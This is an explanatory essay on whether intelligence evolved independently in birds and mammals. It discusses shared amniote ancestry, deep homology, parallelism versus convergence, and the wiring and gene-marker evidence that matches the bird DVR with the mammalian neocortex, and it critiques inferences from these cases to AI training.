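# Deep homology and shared ancestry in the case for convergent intelligence in birds and mammals

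## The claim that intelligence evolved twice, and the brains it compares

Corvids, the family of birds that includes crows, ravens, jays and jackdaws, do about as well as great apes on several tests of problem-solving and self-control, despite having far smaller brains. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün compares a bird's 10-gram brain with a chimpanzee's 400-gram brain. Birds also lack a neocortex, the six-layered sheet of tissue that all mammals have and that neuroscientists long took to be the seat of reasoning.

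Many biologists conclude that complex cognition evolved separately in birds and in mammals. In discussions of artificial intelligence, people often infer from these two origins that strong optimising processes tend to produce intelligence.

Both conclusions depend on how independently intelligence evolved in birds and mammals. Their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago and already had a forebrain, which both groups inherited and then altered in different ways. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the similarity between crows and apes comes from that inheritance.

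The likeness appears in varied tasks. In one, an animal must take food from a transparent tube through the open end instead of reaching straight for it and hitting the wall. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, found that ravens, with brains of 14.5 cubic centimetres, matched the perfect score of chimpanzees, with brains of 368 cubic centimetres. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted a set of tests designed for primates and reported that young ravens performed much like adult apes at comparing quantities and working out causes, though they had difficulty with other tasks. New Caledonian crows also make tools from leaves and use them to get food.

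### The amniote split

Mammals, birds and other reptiles form the amniotes. They are named after the amnion, a membrane around the embryo that keeps it from drying out, which allowed early amniotes to lay eggs on land. The deepest split among living amniotes separates mammals from reptiles, including birds. A crow is therefore more closely related to a lizard than to an ape, and the last common ancestor of crows and apes is also the last common ancestor of all living amniotes.

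Biologists date this split from fossils and from genetic differences between living animals. Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues (2025), in *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution*, collected 30 recent genetic estimates, which range from 308.5 to 334.7 million years, with a median of 319. Fossil dates long seemed to match. *Hylonomus*, an early reptile from Joggins in Nova Scotia, comes from rocks 317 to 319 million years old. *The Making of Calibration Sausage Exemplified by Recalibrating the Transcriptomic Timetree* uses this fossil to propose that the split happened at least 318 million years ago. But geneticists use known fossils to calibrate their estimates, as Long and colleagues point out, so the match is weaker support than it seems.

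A sandstone slab from Victoria, Australia, probably between 354 and 359 million years old, carries the footprints of an animal with claws. Claws are almost universal in amniotes and unknown in their nearest extinct relatives, so Long and colleagues attribute the tracks to an early reptile, or at least to an animal close to the split. That would make amniotes some 35 to 40 million years older than usually thought. Steven Salisbury, commenting in Scientific American's *Newly Discovered Fossil Tracks May Rewrite Early History of Reptiles*, called the discovery exciting but said its importance depends on whether the tracks have been read correctly. Even if the older date holds, it lengthens the separate histories of the lines leading to birds and mammals by only about a tenth, and both lines still descend from a common ancestor and inherited whatever forebrain it passed on.

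Jarvis, Güntürkün and Bruce (2005), in *Avian brains and a new understanding of vertebrate brain evolution*, warn against picturing the last common ancestor of birds and mammals as a lizard and using a living lizard's brain as a model of the ancestral one. Mammals and reptiles both descend from early amniotes that belonged to neither group, and a lizard's brain has had as long to change since then as a human's. The ancestor's brain has left no trace, and the intermediate forms on the way to mammals are extinct, so biologists infer everything they believe about the ancestral forebrain by comparing living animals.

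### Two forebrains

Neurons are the cells that a brain uses to pass signals. Excitatory neurons raise the activity of the cells they contact. In the pallium, they do this by releasing the chemical glutamate. Inhibitory neurons lower the activity of the cells they contact by releasing another chemical, GABA.

All vertebrate brains have three main divisions, the hindbrain, midbrain and forebrain. The largest part of the forebrain is the cerebrum, or telencephalon. The thalamus, which in humans lies beneath the cerebrum, sends it information from the eyes, ears and skin. The cerebrum has an upper part, the pallium, and a lower part, the subpallium. The subpallium contains the basal ganglia, groups of neurons that help to start planned movements, hold back unwanted ones and learn new ones.

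In mammals, the pallium includes the neocortex, the hippocampus (important for memory and navigation), the piriform cortex (for smell) and parts of the amygdala. The six layers of the neocortex have different roles in handling information. Signals from the thalamus arrive mainly in the fourth layer. Neurons in the second and third layers connect to other parts of the cortex, while neurons in the fifth and sixth send signals out of the cortex, some of them to the brainstem and spinal cord to control movement. Every main group of living mammals has this six-layered structure, including the egg-laying platypus and echidnas, and no other animal does. Jarvis and colleagues infer that mammals inherited it from an ancestor that lived more than 200 million years ago, well after the amniote split.

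Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the pallium fills about 75 per cent of the cerebrum in adult birds, as it does in mammals. The hyperpallium lies on top. Below it, a thick mass of tissue called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) bulges into the fluid-filled cavity of the cerebrum. Other reptiles also have a DVR, but mammals do not. Most neurons in the bird pallium sit in clusters called nuclei, whereas the mammalian neocortex has layers.

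Bird and mammal brains are much more alike in how signals flow through them than in their architecture. In birds, the thalamus sends visual, auditory and touch signals to parts of the hyperpallium and to the nidopallium, a division of the DVR. Other pallial neurons process this information further. Neurons in the arcopallium, another division of the DVR, and in part of the hyperpallium then send commands to neurons in the brainstem and spinal cord that drive movement. This sequence of thalamic input, internal processing and motor output is much like that in the mammalian neocortex.

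Parts of the bird pallium do have layers. *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) describes work that used polarised light to trace the direction of individual nerve fibres. It revealed layers and columns in the sensory areas, with small repeating circuits somewhat like those in a mammal's cortex. This arrangement is absent from the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region at the back of the nidopallium whose function resembles that of the prefrontal cortex, the mammalian centre of planning and decision-making.

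### How anatomists misread the bird brain

For most of the twentieth century, textbooks described the bird cerebrum according to a theory that the German anatomist Ludwig Edinger developed between 1885 and 1908. Edinger combined Darwinian evolution with the much older idea of a ladder of nature, with fish at the bottom and humans at the top. He thought each new group of vertebrates had added a more advanced part to the cerebrum, on top of the older ones. He believed the old parts governed instinct, while the new parts governed learning and intelligence.

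Edinger had an anatomical reason for placing birds low on this ladder. In mammals the outer cerebrum is layered, while the basal ganglia are clusters of neurons beneath the fluid-filled cavity. In birds most of the cerebrum consists of clusters beneath that cavity. He and his successors therefore concluded that nearly all of it was overgrown basal ganglia, and they gave its parts names ending in "-striatum", after the striatum, a large part of the mammalian basal ganglia. On this account, most of a bird's cerebrum served instinct and almost none of it served thought. Some researchers disagreed, but an influential 1936 textbook by Ariëns Kappers, Huber and Crosby made the names standard.

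The evidence against them built up from the 1960s. In mammals, the striatum is rich in the enzyme acetylcholinesterase and in nerve endings that release dopamine. In birds, researchers found both markers only in a fairly small region near the base of the cerebrum, not in the large masses above it. Studies that traced nerve fibres then showed that these masses receive sensory input from the thalamus, as the neocortex does. In embryos, the masses also express genes typical of the pallium.

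Anatomists nevertheless kept using the old names. Harvey Karten and William Hodos, who published the first comprehensive atlas of the pigeon brain in 1967, already doubted that the "striatum" regions belonged to the basal ganglia, but they kept the names because everyone used them. As a result, according to Jarvis and colleagues, neuroscientists who worked on mammals habitually assumed that findings from birds were about the basal ganglia or were irrelevant.

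A group of specialists finally replaced the names at a meeting at Duke University on 18–20 July 2002. Reiner, Perkel and colleagues (2004), in *The Avian Brain Nomenclature Forum*, record the procedure. Each new term needed the approval of 80 per cent of the vote. Established scientists had a full vote, postdoctoral researchers half a vote and students none. The main divisions of the bird pallium have had these names since:

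| Present name | Older name | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpallium | Upper part of the hyperstriatum | Top of the pallium |
| Mesopallium | Lower part of the hyperstriatum | Below the hyperpallium; at least part belongs to the DVR |
| Nidopallium | Neostriatum | DVR |
| Arcopallium | Most of the archistriatum | DVR |

The forum's members agreed that the bird pallium as a whole and the mammalian pallium as a whole are homologous, meaning that both groups inherited the structure from their common ancestor. They did not agree that any particular part of one corresponds to a particular part of the other. Reiner and colleagues judged the evidence for such one-to-one matches insufficient everywhere in the pallium except the piriform cortex. It was still an open question whether the DVR and the neocortex are the same inherited structure in two shapes or evolved separately, so the forum deliberately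 chose names that did not assume an answer.

### From two brains to a general tendency

The bird-mammal comparison is sometimes used as evidence about intelligence everywhere, but the argument for doing so is seldom stated in full. Its central step, the attractor inference, is that if a trait evolved repeatedly, then optimising processes tend toward it from many starting points. An optimising process here is any procedure that keeps what works better and discards what works worse, such as natural selection or the training of an AI system. When reconstructed, the argument has five premises.

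1. Birds and mammals both have complex cognition.
2. Their common ancestor lacked it.
3. The two origins were independent.
4. Independent origins show that the outcome does not depend on the starting point.
5. So other optimising processes, AI training included, will tend toward it.

The first premise rests on behaviour and is fairly secure, although *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* notes that many corvid feats could be specialised adaptations, such as a jay's memory for hidden food, rather than products of a general ability to solve new problems. Shared ancestry does not affect this premise. It is a possible confound for the next three, because it could have produced the similarity without any general tendency toward it.

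The second premise is plausible for full abilities such as planning and toolmaking, but doubtful for some of their components. Nobody can test the ancestor, and "complex cognition" covers many abilities that need not have appeared together. Jarvis and colleagues note that the hippocampus supports memory and spatial mapping in fishes, reptiles, birds and mammals. An early amniote very probably had those capacities too. It may have been unable to plan or make a tool and still have passed on several of the components from which those abilities evolved in its descendants.

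Biologists often defend the third premise, sometimes rather quickly. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* infers convergent evolution, driven by similar social and ecological pressures, from comparable performance and a separation of more than 300 million years. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* adds that mammals and birds seem to have evolved large brains by two independent routes. But a long separation does not by itself make two origins independent, because two lineages can each evolve a new structure using the same inherited genes and cell types, which biologists call deep homology. The Quanta article covers studies, published in *Science* in February 2025, that show signs of this. They favour separate origins for the complex circuits of birds and mammals, but also find that the two groups share inhibitory neurons and some of the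 DNA that influences how the neocortex and the DVR develop. Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, are more guarded than most about the use of memory to plan ahead. They think convergent pressures are likely but consider the precise evolutionary pathways an open question.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also its most vulnerable premise. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution* comes close to asserting it, arguing that human-like intelligence does not depend on descent from apes because capuchin monkeys, elephants, whales and certain birds independently evolved many of the same traits. These animals differ in body, habitat and way of life, but they are all amniotes and share an inherited forebrain. Jarvis and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the six-layered cortex is not the only architecture able to support complex cognition. Crows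 are good evidence for that, but much weaker evidence that complex cognition would arise without a pallium, or without the cells and developmental genes that come with one. Maria Tosches, who studies the development of vertebrate brains at Columbia University, limits her claim in the same way, telling Quanta that there are "limited degrees of freedom" in building an intelligent brain, "at least within vertebrates".

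The fifth premise goes beyond anything the biologists in the Quanta article propose. Niklas Kempynck, who led one of the 2025 studies, wonders instead whether engineers could build an artificial intelligence by imitating how a bird thinks. Predicting what AI training will produce from what evolution produced in crows and apes requires the strong form of premise 4 to hold for starting points that share no ancestor with amniotes.

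## Homology, deep homology, parallel evolution and convergence

Whether complex cognition evolved independently in birds and mammals depends on what counts as independent. Biologists have names for the different ways two animals can come to resemble each other, but they disagree about the boundaries between these categories.

### Homology at one level and not at another

Homology is similarity that comes from inheriting the same feature from a common ancestor. A human arm and a whale's flipper have the same bones in the same order, one in the upper limb, two in the lower limb and then those of the wrist and fingers, because humans and whales inherited a forelimb with those bones. The two limbs are homologous even though they do very different jobs. Homoplasy is similarity that lineages acquired separately, and it includes both parallel and convergent evolution.

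*Levels of biological organization and the origin of novelty* uses three criteria to distinguish homology from homoplasy: how similar the features are, where the species that have them sit on the family tree, and whether the same genes and developmental steps produce them. The family tree is often decisive. If two species share a feature and the relatives that branched off between them lack it, either the feature evolved twice or it evolved once and several lineages lost it. The more relatives lack the feature, the more losses a single origin would require.

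*Fossils, genes and the evolution of animal limbs* (Shubin, Tabin and Carroll, 1997) uses the wings of birds and bats to explain that homology depends on the level of comparison. The wings are homologous as forelimbs, since both descend from the front leg of a four-legged ancestor, but not as wings, since that ancestor walked and flight evolved separately in each lineage. A bird flies with feathers attached to an arm whose fingers have shrunk and partly fused, while a bat flies with skin stretched between very long fingers. Their common ancestor, an early amniote, is also the common ancestor of crows and apes, so comparing crow and ape brains reaches back as far as comparing bird and bat wings.

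A claim that two structures are homologous has to specify what they are homologous as. The specialists who renamed the parts of the bird brain in 2002 accepted that the pallium as a whole is homologous in birds and mammals, but they accepted homology for almost none of its parts. Claims about the pallium and the nidopallium are separate, and either can be true without the other.

The wings also illustrate how much separately evolved traits can depend on shared inheritance. Birds and bats evolved flight independently, but both had already inherited a jointed limb and the muscles and nerves that move it. Studying bats as well as birds therefore can't show whether flight can evolve in animals without that limb, and a biologist would have to look at insects to find out.

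### Deep homology

Shubin and colleagues found that much of the genetic machinery that lays out a limb in the embryo is similar in flies and chicks, although insect and vertebrate appendages are not homologous. The lineages leading to insects and vertebrates separated more than 500 million years ago. Amphioxus, a small fish-like relative of the vertebrates, and other early branches on the vertebrate side of the tree have no limbs.

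Flies and chicks use related genes to pattern a growing limb along three axes, from front to back, top to bottom, and base to tip. In the tissue that will become a fly's wing, cells at the rear produce a signalling protein called hedgehog. Cells at the rear of a chick's limb bud produce Sonic hedgehog, the product of a closely related gene. When experimenters switch either gene on at the front as well, the animal develops mirror-image duplicates of parts of the limb. The gene *apterous* is active in the top half of the fly's wing, and a related gene, *Lmx-1*, is active in the top half of the chick's limb bud. In both animals, outgrowth from base to tip begins along the border between cells where a gene of the *fringe* family is active and cells where it is not.

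Shubin and colleagues considered two explanations for why insects and vertebrates use the same genes to build limbs. Each lineage might have recruited these genes independently, one at a time and by coincidence. Or their common ancestor might already have used the genes together to shape some outgrowth of the body wall, not necessarily a limb, and both lineages then reused the system. They preferred the second explanation, mainly because of a gene called *Distal-less*, which is active towards the tips of outgrowths in six major animal groups. These outgrowths include the legs of insects, the limb buds of vertebrates and the tube feet of starfish and their relatives. *Distal-less* encodes a transcription factor, a protein that switches other genes on and off. An animal has hundreds of transcription factors, so six groups are unlikely to have recruited the same one by chance.

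Deep homology is the sharing of inherited genetic and developmental machinery by structures that were not inherited from a common ancestor. The term applies only where the structures had separate origins, so evidence of deep homology is compatible with the claim that something evolved twice. It concerns the inherited machinery from which each lineage could build. Shubin, Tabin and Carroll (2009), in *Deep homology and the origins of evolutionary novelty*, extended the idea to eyes and to the giant horns of beetles, and concluded that many new structures evolved separately from a foundation of old regulatory circuits. The genes behind birdsong and human speech may be another example.

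In 1997, Shubin and colleagues cautioned that some of the matching genes in flies and chicks are relatives within a gene family, not strict counterparts. They also warned that a comparison of only two groups can support many arguments, so they gave great weight to the evidence from *Distal-less* in four more groups. Birds and mammals are also only two groups, so the forebrains of lizards, turtles and amphibians matter a good deal in deciding what crows and apes inherited from their common ancestor.

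### The eye

Textbooks long presented the eyes of squid and vertebrates as the standard example of convergence. Both are camera eyes, in which a single lens focuses an image onto the retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells, but they develop very differently. A vertebrate's retina grows outwards from the embryonic brain, and its light-detecting cells lie behind the nerve cells that serve them, pointing away from the light. A squid's retina folds inwards from the skin, and its light-detecting cells point towards the light. The common ancestors of squid and vertebrates probably had no camera eye, since most of the lineages between the two groups lack one.

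In August 1994 Rebecca Quiring, Uwe Walldorf, Urs Kloter and Walter Gehring reported a discovery that complicated the example. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained it in *Common Pathways of Illumination* (1994). Mammals have a gene called *Pax6*, whose protein contains a stretch of 130 amino acids that has hardly changed over time; mice and zebrafish differ at one position in it. A mouse with one faulty copy of *Pax6* has small eyes, and a mouse with two has none. In humans a faulty copy causes aniridia, in which the iris develops only partly. Quiring and her colleagues found a fruit fly gene whose protein matches the mammalian one at 94 per cent of those positions. This was *eyeless*, which geneticists already knew from flies with missing or damaged eyes.

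Quiring's group concluded that biologists had to reconsider whether insect and vertebrate eyes originated separately. The group had also found similar sequences in a squid but had not yet tested their function. Gould went further, saying that the gene held much of the developmental blueprint for eyes.

Later experiments both supported this view and limited it. In 1995 Gehring's laboratory switched the fly gene on in parts of the larva that normally become legs, wings and antennae, and eyes grew there. The mouse gene had the same effect when the researchers put it into flies, and in 1997 another team reported that squid *Pax6* did too. So the genes are similar enough to substitute for one another after more than half a billion years of separate evolution. But the eyes were always faceted fly eyes, even when the gene came from a mouse. *Pax6* seems to start the building of an eye, while the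 rest of the animal's genes determine what kind of eye it becomes, so "blueprint" is too strong a word.

The light-sensitive cells also have inherited features. All animal eyes detect light with opsins, a family of proteins so similar across animals that they must have a common origin. Held's *Deep Homology?* describes how the light-detecting cells of humans and flies begin as ordinary surface cells covered in tiny finger-like projections and develop stacks of membrane containing about 40,000 opsin molecules per square micron. Insects and squid form these stacks by expanding the finger-like projections, whereas the rods and cones of vertebrates form them by expanding a cilium, a single hair-like structure on the cell.

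Biologists usually explain this by supposing that the common ancestor already had light-sensitive cells with finger-like projections. Their descendants still detect light for vision in insects and squid, but in vertebrates they became the retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. If that is right, both kinds of camera eye contain descendants of the same ancestral cell type, doing a different job in each. A search for matching cells in the brains of birds and mammals could run into the same difficulty, because a cell's present role is a poor guide to its ancestry.

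The lens gives the clearest sign of separate origins. Its transparency and focusing power come from densely packed proteins called crystallins. Vertebrates and squid evolved their main crystallins from unrelated proteins that originally had other functions in the body. Both groups inherited *Pax6*, opsins and some cell types from a common ancestor, then separately evolved the camera eye's cup, lens and image-forming arrangement.

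Gould thought some shared components matter more than others, and opsins impressed him less than *Pax6*. He argued that an outhouse and the Great Wall of China may both use bricks from one ancient tradition of brickmaking, but this reveals little about the buildings. The shared design of Chinese and American cars is far better evidence of a common source. The neurotransmitters glutamate and GABA are like the bricks. Animals with very different nervous systems use them, so their presence in both crows and apes is weak evidence of how either came to solve problems. A shared programme for building a particular part of the pallium would be much stronger evidence.

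Gould also disliked the habit of treating inherited constraints only as limits. Darwin had noted that eyes could evolve only because some nerves were already sensitive to light. Gould argued that without such prerequisites, selection may have nothing to build with, however useful the result would be. Ichthyosaurs, marine reptiles that lived alongside the dinosaurs, evolved a dorsal fin much like a fish's, although their ancestors had lived on land without one for about 100 million years. Gould speculated that those ancestors might have kept the developmental information for making fins all that time without using it. This is hard to credit as stated, because unused genes tend to decay. However, genes that keep another function do not, and a lineage can return them to an old use or put them to a new one.

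### The same gene, again and again

Parallel evolution occurs when similar features evolve separately through the same inherited mechanisms. It is a stricter category than deep homology because the shared mechanisms must explain the similarity. For example, squid and vertebrates share *Pax6*, but this does not explain why both have a lens.

The threespine stickleback, a small fish of northern coasts, is a much better example. Marine sticklebacks have a pelvis with a pair of sharp spines, which make them hard for larger fish to swallow. After the last ice age, they colonised many newly formed lakes, and populations in some of these lakes separately lost most or all of the pelvis. Spines are probably less useful in lakes with few predatory fish, and growing them takes calcium, which some lakes lack. Insects that hunt small fish may also be able to grab them by the spines.

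The gene behind many of these losses is *Pitx1*. It helps to form the jaw and the pituitary gland as well as the pelvis, so losing it altogether would seriously harm a fish. Frank Chan, David Kingsley and their colleagues reported in 2010 that fish without a pelvis still had the gene intact but had lost an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on in particular cell types. This enhancer switches *Pitx1* on in the developing pelvis. Nine of the thirteen pelvis-reduced populations examined had deletions in this region, and the deletions differed in extent, which indicates that they happened separately. When the researchers gave embryos of such fish a copy of *Pitx1* with a working enhancer, some grew pelvic structures.

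Lake populations of sticklebacks have also repeatedly lost most of the bony plates on their sides, but in most of them the loss comes from the same old variant of a gene called *Eda*, which a few marine fish still carry. The mutation arose once, and selection has acted on it many times since. Stern (2013) calls this "collateral" evolution, because the lineages draw on a variant they already share, and keeps the word "parallel" for separate mutations in different lineages.

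Toes provide an example over much longer periods. When lizards, dinosaurs or hoofed mammals evolved feet with fewer toes, they usually lost the outer ones first and kept the third, the fourth or both. Horses walk on the third, and cattle on the third and fourth. Shubin and colleagues point out that mice with certain limb-building genes disabled show a similar pattern, with the middle toes the most stable. In many of these mice, the toes that change are those that form last in the embryo. This suggests that the way amniotes build a foot makes some reductions easier than others. The tendency has exceptions, since the hands of meat-eating dinosaurs lost fingers in a different order.

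Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of similar features from different starting points or by different mechanisms. The lenses of squid and vertebrates are convergent in this sense, as are the wings of insects and birds as surfaces for flight, even though the genes that pattern the wings are deeply homologous. Many authors use "convergent" more broadly, for any separate origin. This broader use is a problem only when someone cites a convergence as proof that the starting point made no difference.

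### Does parallelism differ in kind from convergence?

Some biologists call similar features parallel when they evolve in close relatives and convergent when they evolve in distant ones. They reason that close relatives still have much the same genes and so tend to change in the same ways, whereas distant relatives have to evolve the feature by different routes. In 2008 the biologists Jeff Arendt and David Reznick argued that genetic evidence had undermined this reasoning. Distant species sometimes evolve the same feature through the same gene, and populations of a single species sometimes evolve it through different genes.

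Animal colouring illustrates Arendt and Reznick's argument that populations of one species can evolve the same trait through different genetic changes, while distantly related species can evolve similar traits through the same gene. Rock pocket mice are sandy-coloured on sand and dark on old lava. On one lava flow in Arizona, their darkness comes from changes in the gene *Mc1r*, but dark mice of the same species on lava in New Mexico do not have those changes. *Mc1r* also accounts for dark or pale colouring in some birds, lizards and cats. Arendt and Reznick concluded that parallelism and convergence are at best two ends of a continuum, and that biologists should call every separate origin convergent. Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, likewise notes that similar traits come from similar genetic changes in some cases and from different changes in others.

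This is a strong argument against defining parallelism by evolutionary distance, but a much weaker one against defining it by mechanism. If parallelism means reuse of the same inherited machinery, then the Arizona and New Mexico mice are not a case of it at the level of the gene, however closely related they are, while a lizard and a bird that both have changes in *Mc1r* may be. Distance is still a rough guide, because in published cases, populations with an older common ancestor are less likely to reuse the same gene. Even so, reuse remains fairly common among distant relatives. A separation of 320 million years makes shared machinery less likely to explain a given similarity, but does not rule it out.

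Defining parallel evolution by mechanism is also difficult, because biologists must decide how similar the mechanisms have to be. All animals inherited DNA and proteins that read it, so on a loose standard every similarity between animals is parallel. If the mutations must be identical, the *Pitx1* deletions do not qualify, since they differ from lake to lake. *Parallelism, deep homology, and evo-devo* describes several responses to this problem. Some biologists group parallelism with homology and leave convergence as the only true homoplasy. Others treat parallelism as a transition between the two, reserve the term for changes in genes, or would drop it.

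In *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002), Gould argued that parallelism should be kept separate from convergence because convergence shows the power of selection to produce the same result from different materials, while parallelism shows the power of inherited development to steer different lineages in the same direction. On his account, counting a parallel case as convergent would attribute to selection what was due to inheritance. Pearce (2012), in *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution*, defends a clarified version of this account. He argues that two recent attempts to draw a sharp line between parallelism and convergence fail, for different reasons, but that the distinction can survive grey areas.

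The philosopher Russell Powell has also defended the distinction. In *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, Powell and Mariscal (2015) apply the distinction to Gould's well-known claim that the history of life would come out very differently if it were replayed. Critics of Gould cite cases of repeated evolution as evidence against him. Powell and Mariscal reply that these critics treat all the cases as equivalent. An outcome might recur reliably within one large group, whose members share a way of developing, yet be unattainable for animals outside it. Gould's view allows for this pattern and arguably predicts it, so repetition within a group does not refute him. The cognition of crows and apes may be a repetition of this kind, within the amniotes.

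### Powell's test

Powell (2007), in *Is convergence more than an analogy?*, proposes a way to tell parallel from convergent cases that borrows an idea from the theory of causation. One cause "screens off" another if, once the first is known, the second adds nothing to the explanation. Applied to repeated evolution, the test comes down to whether the shared developmental cause explains the repetition and leaves external selection little to add. Write *T* for the repeated trait, *M* for the inherited machinery and *S* for the selection pressure. The machinery screens off selection if

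P(*T* | *M* and *S*) = P(*T* | *M*), while P(*T* | *M* and *S*) ≠ P(*T* | *S*).

Selection does not change the probability of the trait when the machinery is already in place, whereas the machinery still changes that probability when selection is already acting. Probabilities in biology cannot be expected to be exactly equal, so in practice the test is how much selection adds to the probability of the trait once the machinery is in place.

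The camera eye is fairly clearly convergent. Many animals have *Pax6*, but few of them have a camera eye. Gould mentions a flatworm and a ribbon worm that have the gene and only simple eyespots. He also reports that, of some thirty-five major animal groups, about thirty evolved at least eyespots but only six evolved eyes that form images. Having *Pax6* therefore does little to predict a camera eye, while selection for sharp vision helps a great deal to predict one. Powell considers whether *Pax6* is causally sufficient for an eye, and on these figures it is not sufficient for one that forms an image. The result changes if the trait is "an eye that *Pax6* helps to start". Squid, flies and mice very probably inherited that trait from a common ancestor, and the advantages of vision do not explain why this gene, rather than another, helps to start the eye.

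The stickleback is harder to fit to this test. Marine sticklebacks have *Pitx1* and the same enhancer but keep their pelvic spines, so conditions in the lakes predict the loss of the pelvis, while the inherited machinery alone does not. Under a strict reading of the test, this loss would not count as parallel evolution, even though it is one of the best examples of parallelism that biologists have.

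A defender of the test could reply that it should apply to a narrower question. Selection explains why lake fish lost the pelvis, but not why so many populations lost it by deleting the same enhancer. Inherited developmental machinery explains that better, because deleting this enhancer is one of the few simple changes that remove the pelvis and spare the jaw and pituitary. Toes fit this reading too, since running on hard ground may favour fewer of them, while inherited development helps determine which ones are lost. The test then separates the part of a repetition that selection explains from the part that inheritance explains, and most cases will have both. This result is more modest than a clean division of cases into parallel and convergent, but it suits brains better, since nobody doubts that selection had some part in the cognition of crows and apes.

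### Levels in the brain

The question "Did intelligence evolve twice?" needs to specify a level, as does the question of whether bird and bat wings are homologous. An ability depends on brain regions, which consist of circuits, which consist of cells, which develop under the control of genes. Ancestry can differ between these levels. Insects and vertebrates evolved limbs separately but share inherited genes for laying them out, so inherited genes do not imply an inherited organ. The genes that lay out an inherited organ can also change. Shubin and colleagues note that insect wings and legs both probably derive from one ancestral appendage, though partly different genes now control their layout.

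If crows and apes evolved an ability separately, its evolution was parallel to the extent that the similarity comes from circuits, cells or gene networks inherited from their common ancestor, and convergent to the extent that each lineage evolved its own.

| Level | What "same by inheritance" means | Question about birds and mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Both versions descend from one gene in the common ancestor | Are the same genes active in corresponding parts of the two forebrains? |
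| Regulatory network | The ancestor already had this set of genes switching one another on and off | Do inherited networks build the DVR and the neocortex, or did each lineage assemble its own? |
| Cell type | The ancestor had this kind of neuron, and both groups kept it, perhaps with a new job | Which excitatory and inhibitory neurons are older than the amniote split? |
| Circuit | The ancestor's neurons already had this pattern of connections | Did the route from thalamic input to motor output exist before the split? |
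| Brain region | The ancestor had this region, growing from the same part of the embryo | Are the DVR and the neocortex one region in two shapes? |
| Ability | The ancestor could already do it | Which components of planning, self-control and tool use did early amniotes have? |

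## Matching bird and mammal brains by wiring or by embryonic origin

Neuroanatomists have mostly looked for the neocortex's counterpart in birds by comparing either the connections between neurons in adult animals, which led them to the DVR, or the parts of the embryo each structure grows from, which led them to the hyperpallium. If the embryologists are right, most of the DVR corresponds to the mammalian amygdala, which handles fear and other emotional responses, and the DVR's resemblance to the neocortex evolved separately. The neurobiologist Fernando García-Moreno told Quanta Magazine that neither camp seemed to want to resolve the disagreement, and that each "kept working on their own method".

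### The three-station circuit

When a pigeon looks at a grain of corn, signals pass from its eye to the midbrain and then to the nucleus rotundus, a part of the thalamus. The nucleus rotundus sends them to the entopallium, a region within the nidopallium whose neurons respond to simple features such as colour, brightness and the orientation of edges. The entopallium passes the signals to the surrounding nidopallium and to the mesopallium, where other neurons combine them. One part of the mesopallium helps the bird recognise objects despite changes in their appearance and sort them into categories. Neurons in the arcopallium then send signals out of the pallium to regions that control movement.

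The layers of the neocortex form a similar sequence. Neurons in layer 4, the main target of the thalamus, excite neurons in layers 2 and 3, which connect to the output layers below.

| Station | What its neurons do | Neocortex | Visual pathway of the bird DVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Take in signals from the thalamus | Layer 4 | Entopallium |
| Integrating | Combine signals and pass them on within the pallium | Layers 2 and 3 | Nidopallium around the entopallium, and mesopallium |
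| Output | Send signals out of the pallium | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium |

In mammals, the three stations are stacked within the cortex, which is a few millimetres thick at most, while in birds they are separate clusters of neurons joined by longer fibres.

Harvey Karten worked out much of the bird circuit at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s by tracing fibres in pigeons, and later did the same in owls and chickens. In 1969 he argued that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor. On his account, the ancestor already had neurons of each kind, connected in this order, and they later came to be grouped into nuclei in the lineage leading to birds and arranged in layers in the one leading to mammals. Because the claim is about cells and their connections, the very different shapes of the DVR and the neocortex do not count against it. *Evolutionary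 developmental biology meets the brain* (Karten, 1997) presents the origin of the cortex as an example of the wider problem of how changes in embryonic development produce new anatomical forms.

The match covers more than one sense. In birds, the auditory part of the thalamus sends signals to a region called Field L, much as the auditory thalamus of a mammal sends them to the auditory cortex. Karten's supporters doubt that two lineages would evolve the same chain of connections by accident. Their opponents can attribute the similarity to selection, because any brain that uses detailed sensory information to control movement needs some neurons to receive that information, others to process it and others to issue commands.

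### Genes that mark the stations

If, as Karten hypothesized, the neurons of the entopallium and of layer 4 descend from the same ancestral cells, they should still share some distinctive gene activity. Dugas-Ford, Rowell and Ragsdale (2012) tested this in *Cell-type homologies and the origins of the neocortex*. They used genes that mark particular cortical layers in both rodents and carnivores, which reduced the risk of relying on a peculiarity of mice.

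The genes *EAG* and *RORB* mark the input cells of layer 4, and *ER81* marks the output cells of layer 5. In chickens and zebra finches, the layer 4 genes were active in the entopallium, Field L and the part of the hyperpallium that receives signals from the thalamus. *ER81* was active in the arcopallium and the hyperpallium. In a turtle, both kinds of cell were in the dorsal cortex, a thin sheet on top of the pallium, with the input cells towards the front and most of the output cells further back. Clifton Ragsdale, the senior author, said in *Homolog of Mammalian Neocortex Found in Bird Brain* (UChicago Medicine, 2012) that some people had dismissed Karten's theory because it was based only on connections. The gene activity was separate evidence, and it closely matched the connections.

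A marker chosen because it works in mammals may miss most of the ways bird neurons differ. Steven Briscoe therefore began with birds in his thesis from Ragsdale's laboratory, *Further Contributions to the Study of Neocortical Origins* (Briscoe 2017). He sampled seven regions of the cerebrum in chick embryos, looked for genes especially active in the input nuclei, and then checked where the mouse versions were active. Three more genes, *RORA*, *NR0B1* and *SATB1*, all of which encode transcription factors, marked input cells in both animals. Almost all the other genes in the comparison had different patterns of activity in chicks and mice.

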